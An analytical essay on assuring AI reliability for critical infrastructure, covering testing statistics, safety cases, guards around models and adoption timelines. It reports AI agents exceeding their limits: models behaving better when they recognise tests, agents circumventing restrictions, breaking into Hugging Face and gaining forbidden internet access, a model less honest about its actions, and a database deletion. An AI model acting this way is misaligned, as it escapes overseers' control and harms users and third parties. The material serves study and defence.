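Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that if all we know about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, we should give it only about an even chance of lasting another 1,000. They thought other evidence, such as good development practice and the record of similar systems, would help but could not support a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

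### A million copies

Copies of a model are cheap to run, and a million of them working around the clock would accumulate 3 billion hours of testing in 125 days. But the rule of three assumes that the system stays the same, that the trials resemble its future work, that failures are independent and that somebody notices every failure, and all four assumptions are doubtful for AI.

Developers replace their models within months. Less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had a candidate to succeed it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence expires when the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change. If each change required another 125 days of trials, testing could take up much of a model's useful life.

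A model's work also changes, so a power-dispatch model could run for 125 mild summer days without facing a winter storm. Barak adds that aviation has a fairly simple outcome to track, whether the plane landed safely, while a general-purpose model can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

Identical copies also make the same mistakes. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so nobody can simply multiply their reliabilities. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the copies work in groups of 1,000 on similar tasks, and failures within a group have a correlation of just 0.01, each hour counts as about one eleventh of an independent hour, and the 125 days become nearly four years.

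Failure rates are also hard to estimate from field use. Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports rarely record how much people used the system, so ten known failures could mean a rate of one in a thousand tasks or one in a billion. A developer that collects its 3 billion hours by selling the model also exposes its customers to any failures that occur during the test.

### Models that recognise a test

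Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. More tests of the same kind would also have shown low emissions. An AI model can similarly learn to behave well only when it is being tested, even if nobody programs it to.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

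There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. However, they also found that models behaved better when they believed they were being tested, so they could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

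Those models are now old, and the problem has probably grown. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to see how they act when they think nobody is watching. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports his warning along with a more hopeful view from Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI. Mallen thinks there is now strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they don't do it to serve a long-term goal beyond the task. He also says it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the settings researchers tested.

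If a model recognises 99 percent of its tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 1 percent are informative. Of 48 million clean trials, that is 480,000, enough to support a claim of at most one failure in 160,000. The tester would have to know the 99 percent figure to calculate this, and a model may recognise a test without this being stated in its output.

### What agents did in 2026

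OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model did things that existing tests had not caught. Staff had told it to post the results of one task only to Slack, their messaging service. The task came from a public contest whose rules asked for entries on GitHub, so the model got around its restrictions and posted there. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

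Earlier models stayed within their limits because they were less persistent and gave up on the GitHub step, so their clean record was little evidence of how a more capable successor would behave. The incident also illustrates Barak's concern about contradictions in specifications, since the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, which it had done poorly. The company then replayed some of the earlier situations with new safeguards and judged everything the safeguards missed to be low-severity. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

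In the most serious incident, in July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* says the agents were trying to complete a task. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Those figures are hard to reconcile with any calculation that treats copies as independent. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had breached three organisations during tests.

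On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training gained internet access it was not supposed to have and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

A failure rate can't be calculated from these incidents because nobody has published how many comparable tasks went well. Most also happened in research settings, and Pan and colleagues note that ordinary safeguards were reduced or switched off in the hacking tests. A hospital's invoice agent works under very different conditions. Still, the incidents show that frontier models from two leading companies sometimes exceed their limits while pursuing a task, which is the failure that alignment assurance has to rule out.

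Testing did catch one model before release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in late September not to release as planned. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* and considers the decision good news on balance.

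He is right to give OpenAI credit. A few bad results can show that a model is unfit, even though many good ones can't show that it is fit. The regression also means that a customer who trusted GPT-6 Astra would have had no reason to extend that trust to the next version.

### Reliability as distinct from capability

A highly capable agent can still be unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They evaluated 15 models released over 24 months on two sets of tasks, and measured reliability separately from the average success rate. They found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

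One of their measures is consistency, meaning whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If *p* is the agent's success rate on a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds on the same 80 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time on every task scores 0.36. Both have the same average success rate. The hospital could give the first agent only the invoices it handles well, but it would not know when to check the second.

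Rabanser and colleagues also measured how agents handled rephrased instructions and faulty tools, and whether the agents' stated confidence matched their results. They scored harmful errors separately because a rare catastrophe may barely change an average. They did not test alignment or resistance to attacks, so a perfect score would not provide alignment assurance. Their February study predates the newest models.

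Pan and colleagues would also count a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning as a failure. An agent succeeds, in their view, if it stops and asks a person because it lacks support for a conclusion. This standard is sensible for critical work, but checking the reasoning takes much more effort than checking the answer.

### Safety cases

Because no single kind of evidence is enough, safety engineers combine several in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

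A hospital might want a case for the claim that its agent pays an invoice without the required approval less than once in 100,000 payments. That would allow at most about two such payments a year. The argument could run as follows:

1. Training did not reward the model for skipping approvals. The developer's training records show which tasks it practised and how they were scored.
2. The model has no tendency to skip approvals. It skipped none in 300,000 simulated payments, some with urgent deadlines and some with malicious invoices.
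3. The model has not tried to skip one in practice. Staff found no attempt in three months of supervised use.
4. If the model planned to skip one, somebody would notice. In trials, a monitor that read its reasoning caught such plans.

The steps adapt four claims from Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deception, thinks developers must be able to make these claims about a model's attempts to subvert their controls.

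Writing the argument out shows where it is weak. The 300,000 simulated payments are just enough under the rule of three, but only if the model couldn't tell they were simulated. Three months of real use covers about 50,000 payments, which by itself supports only a claim of at most one failure in about 17,000. The monitor helps only if the model's written reasoning reflects what it is going to do. If the developer updates the model, the hospital has to redo most of the work.

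*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe: it is unable to, controls would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Inability becomes harder to argue as models improve, so safety cases will depend more on controls and trustworthiness.

OpenAI took up the idea on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, where it said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

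Some of the guidelines directly address the problems above. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further training. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each case, and any of them should be able to veto the run.

The guidelines cover only this stage of training and exclude deployment, so a hospital couldn't rely on even a good safety case written under them as evidence about its invoice agent. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concedes that during research "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The company instead depends heavily on limits placed around the model.

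OpenAI is also letting outsiders inspect some of its evidence. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four assessors. One of them, Apollo, will send a team of six for four months to examine OpenAI's four claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement provides less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

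It is still better than the usual practice. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, got four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a standard that several evaluators have adopted.

### The dispute over thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without its standards. In older industries, legislators and regulators usually first decide how much risk society will tolerate. Engineers then write a safety case to show that a particular system meets that threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies choose their own thresholds and state them too vaguely to check, for example by requiring that a model not cause "large-scale catastrophe".

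For comparison, they give the safety integrity levels that engineers use for functions such as an emergency shutdown. The last column of the table below applies the rule of three to the stricter end of each range.

| Level | Permitted failures | Clean trials needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 uses | 300 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
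| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

A developer could run 300,000 trials of many AI tasks in a day. At these levels, choosing trials that represent the intended use is therefore harder than running enough of them. Khlaaf and Myers West have good reason to insist that nobody can assess safety "in general". Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and a high score on a set of puzzles is weak evidence of whether a model can safely help to select military targets.

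Their criticism of alignment research, written in April 2025, has held up less well. They argue that safety is about the harm a system does to its surroundings, whereas alignment research is about the system's intent and often relies on speculation about autonomous models. Since the Hugging Face break-in, an agent acting outside its limits has been a documented hazard, and a hazard analysis that left it out would be incomplete. Engineers could include it and set a threshold for it, as in the hospital's case.

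OpenAI says that its safety cases are less rigorous than aviation's, and attributes this to the unpredictability of new models. That explains the gap, but a customer could equally conclude that such models aren't ready for critical work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, which at least gives outsiders an argument to challenge.

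The two sides have moved closer on who decides what is safe enough. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders now want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They also say society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Their proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

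Khlaaf and Myers West reject proposals to set the threshold at human performance instead, which would let a hospital use the agent once it made no more mistakes than a clerk. Their reason is that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Shared failures also support their position. A careless clerk skips approvals at only one hospital, while a faulty update could make every hospital that uses the model lose money in the same week, even if the model's average over the year still looks better than the clerk's.

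## Assuring the whole system instead of the model

A hospital would need to trust its invoice agent less if ordinary accounting software blocked every unapproved payment. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California, want engineers to build critical AI systems this way. Both have worked on critical software for decades and were among the first to propose structured safety cases.

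Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguish "safe AI", a model that people can trust by itself, from "safe use of AI", a system that prevents harm even when the model inside it is wrong. As AI takes over more of a system's functions, developers tend to focus on safe AI. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this is the opposite of what is required, and call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem".

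### Why engineers put a guard around the model

Engineers need to know how a critical component works, how it fails and why it has the property they want. Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates, so confidence in conventional software depends largely on reading and analysing it. Nobody understands a large neural network that well. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat the model as an untrusted black box and give the critical job to a guard, a simpler component that checks what the model does while the system runs.

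Nuclear engineers already work this way. The processes inside a reactor core are complicated, but *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity are enough to monitor its state. A fairly simple protection system can then keep the reactor within safe limits without a detailed model of the core.

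A guard is useful when checking an answer is simpler than finding it. It then makes the system safer and gives engineers better grounds for believing it is safe. Engineers can also run a second, independently developed model and compare the answers. Bloomfield and Rushby think this probably improves safety significantly, but nobody can say by how much, so it adds less assurance than a guard does.

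Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's proposals is harmful, and the guard misses one in 10,000 of those harmful proposals. If the two errors are unrelated, a harmful proposal gets through once in 10 million proposals. But a model that searches hard for an easy solution may tend to find the proposals that the guard wrongly allows. Engineers would therefore want proof that the guard applies its rule correctly to every possible input. They can often prove this for a short conventional program, and the guarantee then holds however often the model errs.

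Like Khlaaf and Myers West, Bloomfield and Rushby think safety can be judged only for a particular use, so they want AI regulators to focus on deployed systems. One company may use a model to draft letters while another uses the same model to dispatch power plants, and only the second company needs safeguards against blackouts.

In 2024, almost none of the AI safety frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined mentioned such architectures. Developers mostly tried to fix the model by adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Practice has since moved towards their view, and OpenAI now depends heavily on limits around its models. Those limits can also fail, as they did in September when an OpenAI agent got onto the internet during training.

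### A checker for the power grid

Power dispatch suits a guard well. A model proposes which power plants should run and at what output, and a conventional program checks the plan against a rule that grid engineers call N−1: the grid must be able to lose any one component. For power lines, the checker works like this:

1. It calculates the flow on every line and rejects the plan if any flow exceeds the line's rating.
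2. It removes one line from its model of the grid, recalculates the flows and compares them with the ratings again.
3. It puts that line back and repeats the test for every other line.
4. If it finds no overload, it sends the plan to the plants. Otherwise, the grid uses a standard plan that engineers have already checked.

Suppose two identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 megawatts (MW), carry power from a group of wind farms to a city. The model proposes sending 130 MW because wind power is cheap. Each line would normally carry 65 MW, but if one failed, the other would have to carry all 130 MW, so the checker rejects the plan. A plan for 95 MW passes because either line could carry that much alone. For *n* identical parallel lines rated at *C* each, the limit is (*n* − 1) × *C*, which here is 100 MW.

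Finding the cheapest plan means searching a huge number of combinations, while checking a plan for a grid of 1,000 lines takes only 1,001 flow calculations. The check works whether the model made a mistake, contains a backdoor or is pursuing a goal of its own, so nobody has to assure the model for this one property. The standard plan also serves as a fallback if the model stops, though it will usually cost more to run.

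The checker guarantees only that no line will be overloaded in normal running or after the loss of one line, and only if its information is correct. If an attacker falsifies sensor data to show a third identical line in service, the checker will approve the plan for 130 MW, because two lines would remain after a failure and carry 65 MW each. In reality, only one line would remain, and it would have to carry all 130 MW. The checker therefore needs measurements that neither the model nor an intruder in the model's network can alter.

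The checker's model of the grid can also be wrong even when every sensor works. A line rated at 100 MW may be safe only up to 90 MW on a hot afternoon, which would make the 95 MW plan dangerous. Two lines on the same towers may fail together, which a rule about single failures doesn't cover. The Iberian blackout began with high voltage, so that day's plan might well have passed a perfect check for overloaded lines.

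A plan can also satisfy the rule and still do harm. Suppose the model drains a hydroelectric reservoir all autumn to save on gas, leaving too little water for January. Every daily plan would pass the check. Engineers could add a rule about reservoir levels, but only if someone had thought of the hazard.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider hazard analysis and writing good safety requirements among the hardest parts of the work. They say that no modern aircraft accident resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The mistakes were in the requirements or in the analysis and institutions behind them. Before the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, nobody had properly dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor feeding its flight-control software.

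### Formal guarantees

Some researchers want mathematical proof that an AI system will stay within its limits. The 2024 proposal for "Guaranteed Safe AI", which Bloomfield and Rushby quote, has three components: a formal specification of acceptable behaviour, a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier that checks that the system meets the specification in that model. In the dispatch example, the overload rule is the specification, the power-flow equations are the world model, and the checker is a simple verifier.

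A proof can cover infinitely many situations, which testing cannot do. Let *x* be the difference between the grid's frequency and 50 hertz, and suppose a controller always corrects it at a rate proportional to its size, so that d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*, where *k* is positive. The function *V* = *x*² is zero only at 50 hertz, and its rate of change is 2*x* × (−*kx*) = −2*kx*², which is negative everywhere else. The difference therefore shrinks from any starting point.

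A function like *V* is called a Lyapunov function. For a controller that is itself a neural network, finding one by hand may be hopeless, but an AI system can search for one and a small, trusted program can check the result. However, the proof applies to the grid only if the equation describes the grid accurately. If power plants respond with a long enough delay, and the equation leaves that delay out, the frequency can swing further and further from 50 hertz even though the proof is valid for the equation.

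The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Through its Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers".

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had cancelled a funding round for a team to develop specialised AI because he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis Ammann wrote as director in May 2026, reports that the £18 million set aside for that work went to the programme's mathematical tools instead. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely,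 so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall, mathematically proven correct, to protect the connections that now link power grids and water systems to the internet. A US military research programme had shown about ten years earlier that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure, and he hoped AI would make such proofs faster and cheaper to produce.

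Much of ARIA's toolkit was still being planned in May 2026. Ammann describes a shared modelling language that the programme aims to deliver and lists features its infrastructure should have. The programme is due to end in late 2027. A verified firewall would be valuable to a water company, but it wouldn't show whether the company could trust a frontier model to run its pumps.

The main objection to formal guarantees is that nobody can specify the world well enough. The flow of power through a line follows known physics, but specifying "do not harm the patient" would require a mathematical definition of harm and a model of how patients and staff behave. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal explicitly covers only three of the eight steps in critical-systems engineering. The missing steps include the two where engineers most often go wrong, identifying hazards and checking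 that the safety requirements deal with them.

Ammann accepts part of this. As proofs cover more, she writes, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions behind them, so the programme funds better ways for people to inspect both. It also calls for monitors that check whether new observations still fit the world model. Such a monitor could detect that power plants respond more slowly than the equation predicts, but it couldn't supply a safety rule that nobody had thought to write.

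### Work that is hard to check

The main objection from alignment researchers is that guards work only for tasks with a clearly defined safe limit. A checker can calculate whether a power line would carry more than 100 MW, but a defence ministry has no similar way to calculate whether a strategy would prevent a war. To judge the strategy, officials have to predict how other countries would react, which is also the hardest part of writing it.

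Research has the same problem. Suppose a model ranks 50 possible drugs and a company tests the top five. If the model ranked the best candidate 40th, the company won't test it and may never discover the mistake. Scientists could repeat the whole analysis themselves, but then they would gain little from the model.

Software can only partly be checked. A proof can establish that a program never pays the same invoice twice, but not that a records system suits a hospital's doctors. The amount of code makes checking harder. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take people 2 to 17 weeks. She argues that verification hasn't kept pace with the speed at which AI can write software.

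Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of the objection. They write that for general-purpose agents, correctness is hard to specify and to check, even though failures can have significant consequences. They propose research into AI checkers that differ from the models they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable. But demonstrating that a checker is reliable brings back the problem of assuring a model, and the checker may miss the same errors as the model it monitors.

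They also believe that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, is still remote. If it did threaten society, they would look for protection outside the system, for example in "coordinated destructive resistance". That might be a sensible last resort, but it wouldn't help a hospital that needs its AI to keep working.

Lloyd's Register Foundation (2026), a British charity that funds safety research, argues that safe use of an AI system has to go together with its safe creation and operation. This is more convincing than choosing between them. Military intelligence and software rely most clearly on frontier models, and much of the output in both fields is hard to check. Guards suit the electricity sector much better, but frontier models mostly act as advisers there. If developers stopped working on alignment, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, the models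 would be least protected where people already rely on them most. Guards can still reduce the number of tasks for which users have to trust the model.

### Limiting dependence

An operator who can't assure a model or build a good guard for it can still limit how much depends on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend designing critical systems to recover from errors, fail safely when they can't recover, and restore service after a loss. For an AI system, this means limiting the damage it can do and keeping people or simpler machines ready to replace it.

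*SoK* uses the term "bounded deployment" for limiting an AI system's authority. The operator gives the system narrow permissions, isolates it from other systems, requires human approval for some actions and keeps a way to undo them. For example, a hospital could cap its invoice agent's payments at $200,000 a day and have accountants review them each morning. A faulty agent could then lose no more than $200,000 before someone could stop it.

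The cap protects one hospital better than it protects a country. If 1,000 hospitals set the same cap and a shared fault affects all their agents on the same day, together they could lose $200 million. Caps also delay legitimate payments on busy days. Human approval becomes less effective once staff get used to accepting whatever the agent proposes.

Even experts can lose manual skills without regular practice. The US Naval Academy had stopped teaching navigation by the stars, but it started again in 2015, partly because of fears that an enemy could disrupt GPS. The extra training takes some time, but its officers still use GPS every day and lose none of its benefits.

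An organization can practice working without a model and lose little output. In the benefits office described earlier, 25 clerks with a model do the work of 40 without one, so on a day without it they get through only 62.5 percent of the usual load. If they do this one day a month, the office loses 4.5 days of output a year, or 1.8 percent of 250 working days. The clerks keep their knowledge of the benefit rules, and the office learns how quickly a backlog would build up.

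Keeping enough capacity to replace the model completely is much more expensive. The office would have to employ the other 15 clerks as well, so it would save nothing on staff. For some work, such as screening card payments for fraud, the only realistic fallback is a simpler program.

Drills also carry risks. *SoK* points out that infrastructure operators have to run continuously and get few opportunities to test anything. A badly planned drill could cause the outage it was meant to prepare for, so a grid company might begin in a simulator and then run a live drill in one region on a quiet night.

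Companies have a reason to skip this, since rivals that don't pay for spare staff can charge less. A government could require operators of essential services to show in a yearly drill that they can replace an AI system before serious harm begins (*R* < *D*). Operators could still use as much AI as they liked, though customers or taxpayers would pay for the fallback. Switching the model off would test only how quickly staff can take over, so to test how quickly they notice corruption, the operator would also have to insert harmless errors into the model's output and record how long they go undetected.

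## How soon critical dependence will arise

Guards, caps and drills take time to put in place, and estimates of how long operators have before they depend on AI range from a few years to several decades. Much of the gap arises because people are predicting when different things will happen.

### Three clocks

For any critical task, three clocks are running:

- Capability: how long until AI can do the task well enough.
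- Adoption: how long until organisations use AI for that task.
- Loss of the fallback: how long until the people or simpler machines that used to do it can no longer take over in time.

Dependence, which sets *T* in premise 4, begins only when the fallback is gone. People who agree about AI's capabilities can therefore disagree widely about when dependence will begin. Suppose two engineers both expect AI to be able to dispatch power plants by 2028. One expects grid companies to adopt it within two years and to lose their old software and trained staff three years after that, so dependence begins in 2033. The other expects adoption to take 20 years and the fallback to disappear seven years later, so dependence begins in 2055, 22 years after the first engineer's date.

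Fallbacks can disappear at very different speeds. If an office stops training people in a task and 10 percent of its trained staff leave each year, half remain after about six and a half years, or after about three years if 20 percent leave annually. Skills may fade sooner, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests, and an employer that lays off the whole team loses its fallback in a day. Some tasks, such as screening card payments for fraud, never had a human fallback, so dependence begins with adoption unless a simpler program can take over.

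Most of the evidence people cite about when critical dependence will arise tracks only one of the relevant trends. METR's task lengths measure capability, and business surveys measure adoption. Hardly anyone measures the loss of fallbacks that could be used if AI failed.

### The fast view

On the fast view, capability is growing so quickly that dependence will come soon even if adoption lags. If METR's 3.6-month doubling time for task length held, models would take about 20 months to go from tasks that take a person a week to tasks that take a working year, reaching that point by the summer of 2028.

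Amodei described a "very fast exponential" at a summit in India in February 2026, according to *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (Outlook India, 2026). He said the economic impact could still grow much larger even if development stopped, but that operational friction, regulatory uncertainty and inertia slow companies down. Amodei is one of the most prominent believers in fast progress, but he doesn't claim that adoption will be equally fast.

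The argument that adoption will be fast relies on competition. A company whose rivals cut their costs with AI can't wait long to adopt it, and an army that expects its enemies to use AI is under even more pressure. The clearest official statement of this is the January memorandum in which Hegseth ranked slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. By October 2026, people familiar with the Pentagon's operations were already calling Claude a critical tool. The AI companies' fast-growing revenue also shows that customers are paying for more use, but it doesn't show which tasks they use AI for.

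AI can also speed up its own adoption, because coding agents can write the software that connects a model to a company's systems. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it themselves with such tools. The figure comes from a software vendor's summary, Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026).

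The best reply is that something other than software often holds up adoption. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the parts of a job AI speeds up are rarely the bottleneck. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks. Better computers have been on sale all along. AI can also create bottlenecks. Fullstory reports that 80 percent of the digital experience professionals surveyed were spending more time on review.

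### The slow view

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known proponents of the slow view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. New methods have to become products, then organisations have to change how they work, and each step can happen only so fast.

They expect adoption to be slowest where errors have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting criminal risk. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how fast each round of road testing could expand.

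Electrification is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also required new ways of organising and training workers.

In their later guide, the two stress that their argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down, so a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't change anyone's mind about it. They also distinguish a product's release from its use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the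 year before. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan still expected the main effects to take "decades, not months or years".

In the electrification example, the productivity benefits took 40 years to arrive, but dependence can come much earlier. A factory that had scrapped its steam engine for an electric motor stopped when the power failed, whether or not the motor had made it more productive.

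Another example from Narayanan and Kapoor suggests that organizations sometimes adopt AI before it works well. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which partly revealed the diagnosis it was meant to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why complex models spread slowly in medicine, but hospitals were already using this one despite the flaw.

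Many of the speed limits they describe also come from regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which authorises medical devices. These regulators have little authority over armies. The slow view is therefore most convincing for hospitals and least convincing for military intelligence, where reliance on frontier models is already clearest.

### Capability soon, economic effects later

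Barak's position is in between. In January 2025, he forecast general human-level capability between early 2027 and early 2029, with the economic effects taking "significantly longer". He didn't say how much longer, so almost any timing for those effects would fit his forecast.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* expresses doubt that there will be a clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert research and the wide use of agents in high-stakes work. It predicts that by the time an AI is better than people at safety research, society will have integrated AI deeply, "including applications with huge potential for harm". Industries differ in how much error they tolerate and how strictly governments regulate them, so a few could become dependent on AI long before the economy as a whole changes noticeably.

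Barak also gives the example of MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew by 1996 that it had weaknesses, and practical attacks followed in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. He uses the example to show that good practice spreads slowly, but it also suggests that organisations would be slow to remove an AI system that turned out to be unsafe.

Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of middle positions because they think the fast and slow views rest on incompatible accounts of how technology affects society, so combining them risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". That concern doesn't seem to apply to Barak's position, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow adoption even if capability advances quickly. A more serious objection from the fast side is that if AI as capable as people could also redesign the organisations that use it, the delay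 would shrink as capability grew, and "significantly longer" might turn out to be two years.

### Dependence that nobody chooses

All these views treat adoption as a decision. Researchers who write about "gradual disempowerment" worry that people could lose influence over the economy and the state without ever deciding to give up control, as AI replaces human work in many small steps that are each sensible on their own.

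An infrastructure operator could become dependent on AI through its suppliers. Suppose a water company bans AI but buys its pump software from a firm that maintains it with coding agents. Five years later, the supplier's programmers no longer know the code well enough to fix an urgent fault without an agent. The water company would then depend on AI for software repairs, even though it would truthfully answer in a survey that it doesn't use AI.

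Some evidence suggests that AI adoption happens without a decision by management. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, but 23 percent had workers who used it for work tasks. Some of the firms whose workers used AI had not formally adopted it.

AI companies also have a financial reason to make their products hard to remove. *Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapur, cites projections that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering that over five years at a net margin of 5 percent would take $16–32 trillion in revenue a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of the world's economic output. The essay concludes that selling access to models won't be enough, because the leading models are similar and customers can switch cheaply.

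They expect the companies to move into products that are harder for customers to leave, above all "digital workers". They count Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first from a major AI company. An agent that sits in on every team's work picks up knowledge that nobody has written down. Unless the customer can move that knowledge elsewhere, the agent is like an employee that "effectively cannot be fired". A customer can become dependent in this way without deciding to, for example after a manager brings in the agent just to take minutes.

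This outcome is avoidable. Narayanan and Kapur themselves expect businesses to resist digital workers more than any other product, and a contract can require that the customer's data be portable. Being tied to one supplier is also different from being unable to work without AI. A bigger weakness is that the view is hard to test with ordinary data, because it predicts that surveys will miss the dependence. The water company could check for this dependence by asking its supplier to repair a test fault with the agents switched off.

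### What the adoption figures measure

The US Census Bureau has the most detailed series on business use of AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks, with each business answering once every twelve weeks. The survey originally asked whether businesses had used AI to produce goods or services. The share that had done so rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank.

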